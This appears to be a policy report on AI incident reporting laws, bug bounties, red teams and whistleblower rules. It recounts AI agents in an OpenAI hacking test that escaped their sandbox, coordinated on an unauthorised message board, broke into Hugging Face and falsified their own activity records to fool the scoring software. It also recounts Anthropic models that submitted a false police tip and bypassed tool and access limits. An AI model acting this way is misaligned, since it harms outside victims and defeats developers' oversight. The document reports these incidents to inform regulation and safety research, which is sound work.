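The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI launched in 2020 and the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs. Anyone can submit a published account of an incident, usually a news article. Editors check each submission and group accounts of the same event. By 2026 the database held well over 1,000 incidents, ranging from driverless-car crashes to deepfake fraud.

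Researchers can use the database to see what kinds of harm have occurred, and auditors can use it to check for types of risk they have overlooked. It has large gaps because it depends on what journalists and others publish. For example, it is likely to include a crash in San Francisco but not a wrong medical answer that one person read at home. Incidents inside AI companies appear only if someone makes them public.

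A rise in entries is also hard to interpret. The database gained 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023, but more people were using AI and more journalists were writing about it. Nobody can calculate an accident rate from these figures without knowing how much people used each system. Airlines and their regulators can calculate accident rates because they know how many flights took place.

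### What the law requires

The table shows the main legal duties to report AI incidents in the EU, California and New York.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach |
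| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Provider, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents and possible remedies | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
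| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 for many uses. The reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025 and normally covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines for a first report, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

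SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's duty begins in January 2027. According to Arnold and Llerena, both laws and a similar one in Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm:

- someone dies or suffers injury because an outsider stole, altered or gained access to a model's weights
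- someone dies or suffers injury because the developer lost control of a model
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

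SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, according to the text of the law reproduced by CounselStack, so a developer that takes months to notice an incident can still meet the deadline. A California Assembly analysis (2025) instead described the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself.

A developer's report can be short, but it must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, briefly describe it, and state whether it involved internal use of a model. Reports go to the state, not to the public. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that California requires companies to disclose data breaches to the people affected but has no comparable rule for AI incidents.

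SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, they must do this every three months or at another reasonable interval that they choose. Only staff with a specific need may read the summaries. These reports give California some information about unreleased models, although each developer decides how to assess its own.

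### What companies have reported so far

There is little public evidence that the legal duties have produced any reports. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. She also said no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when the state passed it. An absence of reports could mean that companies are breaking the law or that nothing has qualified. California must publish its first anonymised summary of reported incidents in 2027.

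Companies have disclosed more voluntarily. In July, OpenAI described two cases in which models escaped from test environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. SB 53 did not prompt any of these disclosures. Companies may find it easier to admit a failure after a rival has done so, and the publicity may also have led them to search their own records. Either way, the timing suggests that the public had been hearing about only some of the incidents.

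The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It treats SB 53 as a first step, meant to produce evidence for later laws. That is hard if the incidents most informative to lawmakers fall below the reporting threshold.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on two models whose hacking abilities OpenAI was testing. The table shows who knew what at each stage. The entries for OpenAI come from the technical report it later published.

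| Date | What OpenAI knew | What others knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing |
| 27 June | Security staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and let the test continue | Nothing |
| 5–7 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut it down, then resumed hacking tests two days later | The maker of the service's software learned of a flaw in it |
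| 11–13 July | OpenAI had not detected the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder around the end of the attack |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI read about the attack and asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe | Hugging Face told the public and law enforcement, but did not know whose AI was responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert about other activity led staff to evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July |
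| 21 July | Investigation continued | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI told the victim the same day it made the connection, and told the public a day later. A reporting deadline would hardly have made this faster. The long delay came earlier, when OpenAI had warnings but did not understand them or pass them on internally. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that one team had seen signs of the message board in May, but leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it in early July. It also accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

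OpenAI deserves some credit for coming forward, but by then it had strong reasons to do so. Hugging Face had already found the address of an OpenAI system among the attackers' traces and had gone to law enforcement. In terms of the two-company game, exposure was likely, so staying silent was risky.

The first public accounts were partly wrong. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to their test. A week later it added that they had also used accounts on four other services during the incident. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) reports that Hugging Face also corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and which outside organisations were involved. These corrections support a two-stage system. Hugging Face could not name the attacker in its first notice, but customers still learned from it that they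 should replace their access credentials.

On 26 August the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored and were less interested in its answers. Hiding the answers more securely would therefore not have removed the main motive.

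The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, and it gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of what agents had done. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report other than the terms and general scope of the work, but the investigators stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A more serious limit was that they agreed not to examine the warnings in May, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. The report therefore provides independent evidence of what the agents did, but readers must rely on OpenAI's account of when its staff knew.

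According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a fuller investigation should establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, whether their training caused the behaviour and whether the planned repairs would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

### Why the break-in fell below California's threshold

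California's Office of Emergency Services said at the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the only reporting category that could still have applied was the one for deceptive models.

The law excludes only tests designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour itself. KQED reported that it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exclusion arguably does not apply. They are less sure whether the agents deceived OpenAI, and think the hardest point to establish is that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

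Wijk and colleagues later supplied some of the missing evidence when they found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records. In the cases they saw, the falsification was aimed at the software that scored the test, not at OpenAI's staff, so lawyers could still disagree about whether it was deception "against" the developer. But the state had announced its view 16 days before the investigators published this finding. Arnold and Llerena had warned of this problem in July: a reporting duty should produce the information officials need to judge an incident, but SB 53 requires much of that judgement before anyone has to report.

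A better trigger would be something the developer can observe straight away, such as a model gaining access to another organisation's systems without permission. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to file a report in July without first deciding whether its agents had been deceptive.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill but now wants California to strengthen SB 53. California's attorney general announced an investigation into the attack, and in November the state sued OpenAI, the Los Angeles Times reported.

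### The false police tip

The second case caused much less harm but took much longer to come to light. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in and submitted the site's form, indicating that it might know something about a case.

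Anthropic did not discover this for more than two months. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), it told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. Two days later, the police issued a statement and Anthropic published its own report. The police had treated the tip as spam but called the delay "unacceptable", according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

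Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) grouped the tip with other incidents. Models had also run commands on a server through a software flaw, reached data that was supposed to require a token or payment, and bypassed limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

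Anthropic did not name the organisations and limited the details it gave, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a reasonable way to protect a victim, but it means outsiders cannot check Anthropic's judgement that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". The public knows more about Philadelphia because the police chose to speak.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic faced little risk of exposure, because the police probably would never have found out that an AI had sent the tip. Its disclosure is therefore better evidence of willingness to report than OpenAI's was. It is also evidence of poor monitoring, since a company cannot report what it has not noticed. If the public punished Anthropic for the poor monitoring without crediting the disclosure, other companies would learn not to search their old records.

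The tip, which injured nobody and posed no risk of catastrophe, doesn't seem to fit any of SB 53's categories. It is still a good example of a near miss worth reporting. If detectives had believed it, they might have wasted time on a false lead or questioned an innocent person. Other companies that let models practise on live websites could have checked for the same fault in July if they had known about it.

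Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported on 9 October that the administration had quickly responded to the disclosure with a reporting mandate for AI companies. If such a mandate applies to all of them and the government enforces it, a company no longer gains an advantage by staying silent while its rivals report their incidents. The mandate's value will depend on whether it covers incidents like this one, which the state laws leave out.

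### Competition law

The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), calls for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI, and for companies to exchange information, even with competitors, where necessary. This raises a legal concern in the United States, where competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that meet to discuss safety could also exchange information about prices or release dates, or agree to delay their products.

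On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

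The lawsuit concerns an alleged agreement to slow down, not the sharing of incident reports. Telling a rival that a common piece of software has a dangerous flaw does not limit what either company sells. In 2014 the US competition authorities said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law. AI companies already have some arrangements of this kind. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The public does not see what they exchange, so it is hard to tell how much they use the agreement.

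The legal risk grows when companies decide together how to respond. If one company reports that a test is dangerous, its rivals can each decide to suspend similar tests, but if they agree with one another to stop, a court might see a restraint on competition, even if the reason was safety. Companies can reduce the risk by sending reports to a neutral body that removes commercial details and passes on the lessons, so that each company can decide for itself. Official guidance would also help, because a cautious legal department may forbid an exchange that a court would have allowed. In a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

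## Rewarding and protecting people who find flaws

Outsiders who look for flaws often find them before anyone gets hurt. They need somewhere to report flaws, a promise that the company will not sue them, and a reason to do the work. Software companies took about twenty years to learn how to provide these things, and AI developers have copied some of their practices.

### How software companies came to pay hackers

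In the 1990s, a researcher who found a security flaw in a commercial program had no good options. The company might ignore a private report for months. Publishing the flaw put pressure on the company but also revealed it to criminals, and some companies took legal action in response. In 2005, the network equipment maker Cisco sued the researcher Michael Lynn after he showed at a conference that attackers could take over its routers. Researchers could also sell a flaw, sometimes to people who meant to exploit it.

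Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the company about a flaw first and publishes only after the company has had time to repair it. Bug bounties also pay the researcher. Netscape offered one in 1995, and Google, Facebook and Microsoft followed between 2010 and 2013. In 2016 the US Department of Defense invited hackers to attack some of its public websites. More than 1,400 people registered, and they found 138 valid flaws for about $75,000 in rewards. Hundreds of organisations, including Starbucks, now offer bounties, according to *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, a study by Kenway, François and colleagues for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI.

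Bounties work because the company learns of the flaw before criminals do, and the researcher gets money, credit and legal protection. But they are of little use to a company that cannot act on the reports. Kenway and colleagues argue that organisations need "digestive systems", meaning staff and procedures to assess findings and decide which to fix first.

### Why flaws in AI are harder to handle

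AI flaws are usually matters of degree, whereas a typical software flaw either lets an attacker in or does not. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is nearly useless, and even thousands might require only routine retraining. A report of an easy way around the filter is valuable, though. Other AI failures are unacceptable even once, so somebody has to judge how serious each reported flaw is.

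Flaws in AI models are also harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code and test the correction, but an AI developer may have to retrain the model, change its design or tell customers not to use it for certain tasks. Customers usually reach the model over the internet and cannot see which version they are using, so a researcher may be unable to reproduce a flaw after the developer changes the system.

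The third difference is that a flaw in one company's model often exists in others, because developers build their models in similar ways. If a researcher reports the flaw to only one developer, the other models stay vulnerable, but publishing it exposes all of them to attack at once.

### From scope to publication

A bounty programme first sets its **scope**, which lists the systems it covers and the kinds of flaws the company will pay people to report. In its security policy of May 2026, Anthropic invites reports about its code and computer systems but excludes harmful or false answers from its models, which people can report by email. Under the policy, researchers must stop testing once they have proved that a flaw exists, and must not keep any data they come across.

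The company then needs a **severity scale**. Many software programmes use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10. HackerOne's *Severity*, guidance from a company that runs bounties for clients, recommends starting with this score and adjusting it if the effect on the business would differ. There is no agreed equivalent for AI harms such as bias, so each developer has to devise its own scale.

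Payment normally rises with the severity of the flaw. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same cause. With AI, it can be hard to tell whether two requests that produce the same bad answer exploit one flaw or two.

During **triage**, staff sort the reports, try to reproduce each flaw and reject mistakes. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three working days. Flaws that appear only some of the time take longer to reproduce. Five attempts give staff a 97% chance of seeing a flaw that appears in half of all attempts, but they need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one that appears in a tenth.

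This may be why OpenAI (2026) sets a minimum success rate of 50% in its safety bounty for attacks in which an outsider's text takes control of a user's AI assistant. The rule saves work, but the threshold is high. Suppose text on a web page takes control of one in ten assistants that read it. If 1,000 assistants read the page, the attacker controls about 100 of them, yet the attack's 10% success rate is far too low to qualify.

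The company also needs time to repair the flaw before researchers publish it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days. Anthropic sets no such limit in its policy. It supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. It also leaves them free to report similar flaws to other companies, which is important when several models share a flaw. A fixed deadline may do more harm than good for AI flaws that nobody knows how to repair, although users would still benefit from a warning.

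### When rewards backfire

The 2020 report that proposed bias and safety bounties warned that bounties could create perverse incentives. If a company describes what it wants poorly, capable people will spend their time on whatever earns the prize, and newcomers to the field will learn the wrong skills. It also cautioned that there might be too few bounty hunters to conclude that a system is safe when they report no flaws.

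Paying for each report encourages people to send many weak ones, which now take almost no effort to write with AI. According to pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), the volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided to end their bounty because they received so many AI-generated reports, some describing functions that did not exist. HackerOne now permanently bans people for a third offence of this kind. Anthropic rejects unproven reports written by AI and requires a working demonstration.

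A company that wants the good publicity of a bounty without the expense can define the scope so narrowly that hardly anyone qualifies.

### Twitter's bias bounty

In 2020 Twitter users complained that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces. The cropping relied on a model that predicted where people would look first. Twitter tested the model, confirmed that it was biased by race and gender, and in May 2021 began showing standard-sized photos uncropped on phones.

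Twitter (2021) then asked outsiders to find harms it had missed. It published the model and its cropping code, and took entries from 30 July to 6 August 2021 as part of DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Entrants had to measure the harm and explain why it mattered. Four judges with backgrounds in AI and security graded the entries.

The scoring rules were the hardest part to design, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. They had to be concrete enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover harms that nobody at the company had thought of. An entry by Anita Verő, a Cambridge computer scientist, shows how they worked. Verő, in *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, compared photographs of homes and possessions from around the world, and found that the model preferred the rooms of poorer families but the belongings of richer ones.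 She graded her own entry as follows:

- Base points for each type of harm: 20 for stereotyping, 15 for erasure, 20 for under-representation and 8 for damage to reputation, making 63.
- Multipliers: 1.2 for damage, 1.3 for the number of users affected, 1.3 for likelihood, 1.0 for the strength of the evidence and 1.5 for clarity, making 6.3.
- Total: 63 × 6.3 = 396.9.

If Verő had claimed only stereotyping, the same evidence would have earned 20 × 6.3 = 126 points. Entrants so had a reason to list as many types of harm as they could plausibly argue for, which is the kind of incentive the 2020 report referred to. The judges could correct for this, but doing so would be harder in a programme with thousands of entries.

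Over 30 individuals and teams, including a high school student, entered Twitter's bug bounty for AI bias. Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) lists five prizes, worth $7,000 in total.

| Prize | Amount | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | $3,500 | The model preferred slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces |
| Second | $1,000 | It rarely chose people with white hair in group pictures |
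| Third | $500 | It favoured English over Arabic script in memes |
| Most innovative | $1,000 | It preferred emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable | $1,000 | Adding a simple border to a picture could prevent the cropping |

Twitter's own study had concentrated on race and gender, so the contest found new problems. A member of the company's ethics team said the same work would have taken Twitter a year. Twitter promised to use the scoring rules in its internal risk reviews and encouraged other companies to use the findings, because many of them had similar models.

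The contest did not test whether a bounty leads to repairs, because Twitter was already phasing out the model. Kayser-Bril, in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, objected that the company had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm rather than the ones that choose which posts and advertisements people see. He calculated that $7,000 was about two weeks' pay for a software engineer, and noted that some 25 entrants got nothing. He argued that companies pay more for security flaws because customers care about security and the law makes companies disclose data breaches, and that they have no comparable reason to pay for evidence of bias.

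Twitter had described the contest as a first step. In November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off almost all of the team that had run the contest.

### What developers pay for in 2026

The large developers' programmes mostly concern security and dangerous misuse. The table covers five of these programmes. The figures for Google and for OpenAI's minimum payment come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

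| Programme | What it covers | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Flaws in its computer systems and products | Up to $172,000, including bonuses |
| OpenAI, safety | Harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of company secrets, ways round account restrictions | From $250 |
| OpenAI, biological risk (April to June 2026) | A single prompt that gets GPT-5.5 to answer five forbidden biology questions | $25,000 for the first complete success |
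| Anthropic, model safety | A general method of getting detailed, harmful biological information | Up to $35,000 |
| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by AI systems, leaks of users' data, theft of models | Up to $20,000 |

OpenAI raised its top security payment to $172,000 in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Anthropic's top payment for defeating its biological safeguards is about a fifth of that sum, up from $15,000 in 2024 and $25,000 in 2025. In the 2024 and 2025 rounds, participants tested unreleased safeguards, so Anthropic could fix the flaws they found before criminals could use them.

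OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six findings when the forum post appeared, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250. The most likely explanation, according to the post, is that OpenAI's products were already fairly robust, but too few people may have known about the programme, or OpenAI may have been reluctant to pay. Outsiders cannot tell which, because OpenAI does not publish what it accepts and rejects. The post recommends that developers publish real examples of both, with the dangerous details removed.

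Secrecy is strictest for biological risks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need Anthropic's permission to reveal any flaw they found, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's biological bounty also required an application and a non-disclosure agreement.

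There are good reasons to keep a working method of extracting weapons information secret. But a participant who discovers that the same method defeats a rival's safeguards would apparently need Anthropic's permission to warn the rival. Anthropic's security policy expressly allows such warnings, and its model safety programme could do the same. The public also cannot learn how many people tried to defeat Anthropic's safeguards, or how many succeeded, unless Anthropic publishes the figures. Without them, outsiders can learn little from the bounty about whether the safeguards work.

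### Red teams

Red-teamers do similar work by invitation. The company usually pays them for their time, even if they find nothing, and can show them systems it would not open to the public, but it chooses who takes part and what they test. OpenAI selects members of its red team network through an application process and may ask some of them for only five to ten hours of work a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (2026). In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would work alongside its staff, using OpenAI's own models to attack the company's defences.

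The 2020 report also recommended that developers form a shared community of professional red-teamers, with each group specialising in one kind of AI. Members would see the same weaknesses at several companies and could warn the rest of the industry. Small developers could share the cost of experts they could not afford alone. The report did not settle how wide each group's field should be or how members would protect one company's secrets while working for another. It warned that if everyone learned the same methods, they would all miss the same flaws, and companies would feel safer than they were.

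Open contests can bring in people with different methods. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched its red-teaming contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for defeating the safeguards of leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Because the same people can test several companies' models, they can more easily notice flaws that the models share.

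### Standard reports, legal protection and a clearing house

Bounties and red teams reach only the people and problems that a company has chosen. Two proposals would help anyone who finds a flaw.

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits, so a developer would first have to write these down in detail. If many people began using the model for something else, such as asking a general chatbot for medical advice, that use could be added to the stated purpose. Software would check whether a reported flaw could be reproduced, and an independent panel would settle disputes. Without a panel, a developer can dismiss a valid report by saying that some mistakes are within the model's normal range.

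The second proposal came in 2025 from 34 authors, including staff of Google, Microsoft and the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers would use a standard form to identify the system, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and name the policy it breaks. They would also measure how often the bad output appears, because a screenshot of one dangerous answer doesn't show whether the model gives such answers one time in ten or one in a million.

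A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who needed to act on it, such as other developers, companies that had built the model into their products, and government agencies. It would tell the public after a delay. Software has had something similar since 1988, when Carnegie Mellon University set up a coordination centre after a worm disabled much of the early internet. An AI centre would be an attractive target for thieves because it would hold details of unrepaired flaws.

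Longpre and Appel also want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. Researchers need one because many companies' terms of service forbid techniques that testing requires, such as collecting a model's answers automatically. Companies can also close a researcher's account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws.

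In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this policy may not cover all AI research, because testing for biased answers is not necessarily security research. HackerOne (2026) therefore published a standard safe harbour for AI in January. Companies that adopt it agree not to sue researchers, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. The safe harbour covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests a model through another firm's app may not be protected against claims by that firm.

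How well a safe harbour protects researchers depends on its exact wording. Longpre and Appel would protect researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the rules. In its security policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who acted in good faith "in our sole determination", but it makes no promise about closing their accounts. A cautious researcher might accept those terms for a routine bug but not for a finding that would embarrass the company.

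### Doubts about safety bounties

*AI Safety Bounties* (2023), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, concludes that such bounties are worth trying but will probably achieve less than software bounties because AI flaws are harder to fix quickly. The best evidence at the time was discouraging. In 2022 OpenAI invited the public to report problems with ChatGPT, received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credit for using its models. One researcher thought the contest had revealed no new types of failure and had been less useful than OpenAI's red-teaming and outside audits. The researcher blamed mistakes in the design and suggested asking each entrant for several examples of one problem. Twitter's contest, which asked entrants to build a case for one harm, produced more new information from far fewer entries.

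A bounty that requires secrecy may also reduce the number of dangers the public hears about, because many people already test AI models for fun and post what they find.

The most serious doubt is that, as models become more capable, people who try to make them misbehave may cause real harm or learn something dangerous. The report recommends that organisers review this risk every year and stop if it becomes too great. The break-in at Hugging Face, which began as a hacking test, makes the concern more concrete.

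The report prefers a design in which an independent body defines dangerous abilities and pays anyone who shows that a public model has them. Prizes could reach $1 million, and the organisers would publish every finding that was safe to publish. This would take decisions about scope, payment and secrecy away from developers, who run or commission most of the 2026 programmes described above and make those decisions themselves.

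### Employees who report their own company

Outsiders can test a model, but only staff are likely to know that a manager ignored a warning or cancelled a test. The main obstacle to their speaking up is the fear of losing their jobs or shares. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the condition. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

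The law has improved since then but still has gaps.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Other staff, contractors and disclosures to the press |
| California, general labour law | All employees | Suspected breaches of the law | Dangers that break no law |
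| New York, general labour law | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Suspected breaches of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Disclosures to the press |
| EU, Whistleblower Directive | Current and former staff, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Dangers that break none of these laws |
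| US securities law | Employees who report to the securities regulator | Suspected offences such as misleading investors | Dangers that the company has not misled investors about |

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law protects only a narrow group of people who report dangers. An engineer who builds a product and notices a catastrophic risk may not qualify, because assessing such risks is not part of the engineer's job. Red-teamers and auditors who are not the developer's employees do not qualify, even if they work in its offices.

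EU law protects a broader range of people, including those who go to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. US securities law is the only one in the table that offers something like a bounty. If a report leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the person who made it can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected.

An OpenAI team noticed agents using an unauthorised message board in May 2026. If a team member had warned California's attorney general, SB 53 would have protected them only if their job included dealing with risk and they had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had broken the law, or that its activities posed a specific danger of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines one. An unexplained message board would hardly have met that test, although it turned out to be an early sign of the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Whistleblower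 Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, proposed a less demanding test, protecting employees and contractors who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if no one has broken a law.

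## Public oversight and penalties

Avin and colleagues argued in 2021 that audits can support trust only if failing one has meaningful consequences, but they left others to impose those consequences. The EU and three American states have since passed laws with fines for frontier developers. Six leading companies have also made promises to the White House, but there is no penalty for breaking them.

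### Who can make a developer pay

Regulators, courts, public buyers and insurers can all impose a cost on a developer, in different ways.

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Demand documents, order repairs, fine a company or take a product off the market | They need legal powers and staff who can use them |
| Courts | Award damages, order a company to change its conduct and make it hand over internal records | Somebody has to sue, usually after the harm |
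| Public buyers | Refuse to buy an unaudited system, or cancel a contract | Companies that do not want government work can ignore them |
| Insurers | Charge more, demand repairs or refuse cover | Companies can go without insurance unless a law requires it |

A penalty deters a company only if it outweighs what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion can make an extra $50 million by releasing a model before it has finished the safety tests. California can fine it up to $1 million for a violation, so the developer would still profit even if it was certain to be caught. The EU can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $300 million here. The developer would then expect to lose money by breaking the rule if the chance of paying the full fine was more than one in six. Regulators seldom impose the maximum,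 but a company that breaks the rules may also lose customers and staff.

Public buyers can make an audit compulsory in practice without a new law. A company normally needs an independent security assessment under the FedRAMP programme to sell cloud computing to US federal agencies, and agencies could set a similar condition for AI. Federal contractors are also subject to the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, and a person who exposes the fraud can receive up to 30% of the money recovered.

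But public buyers do not always put safety first. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The contracts could require a supplier to pay for removing a model that did not meet the standard.

Insurers have sometimes been good inspectors. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in Connecticut in 1866 when boiler explosions were common, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. A factory owner who ignored their advice could lose cover. Insurers could treat AI developers in the same way, but they have few past losses on which to base premiums, and the largest developers may be able to pay ordinary claims themselves.

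### The rules compared

The table covers the main regimes for frontier developers and the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI. The entries for the American states follow *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Where the EU's penalty has two figures, the higher one normally applies.

| Regime | Main duty | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Start |
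|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and pass a conformity assessment | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems; August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model and, if it poses systemic risk, assess and reduce the risk | The EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
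| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and have a yearly outside audit | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
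| White House accord | Hire an outside auditor, form a safety team and adopt internal controls | Nobody | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

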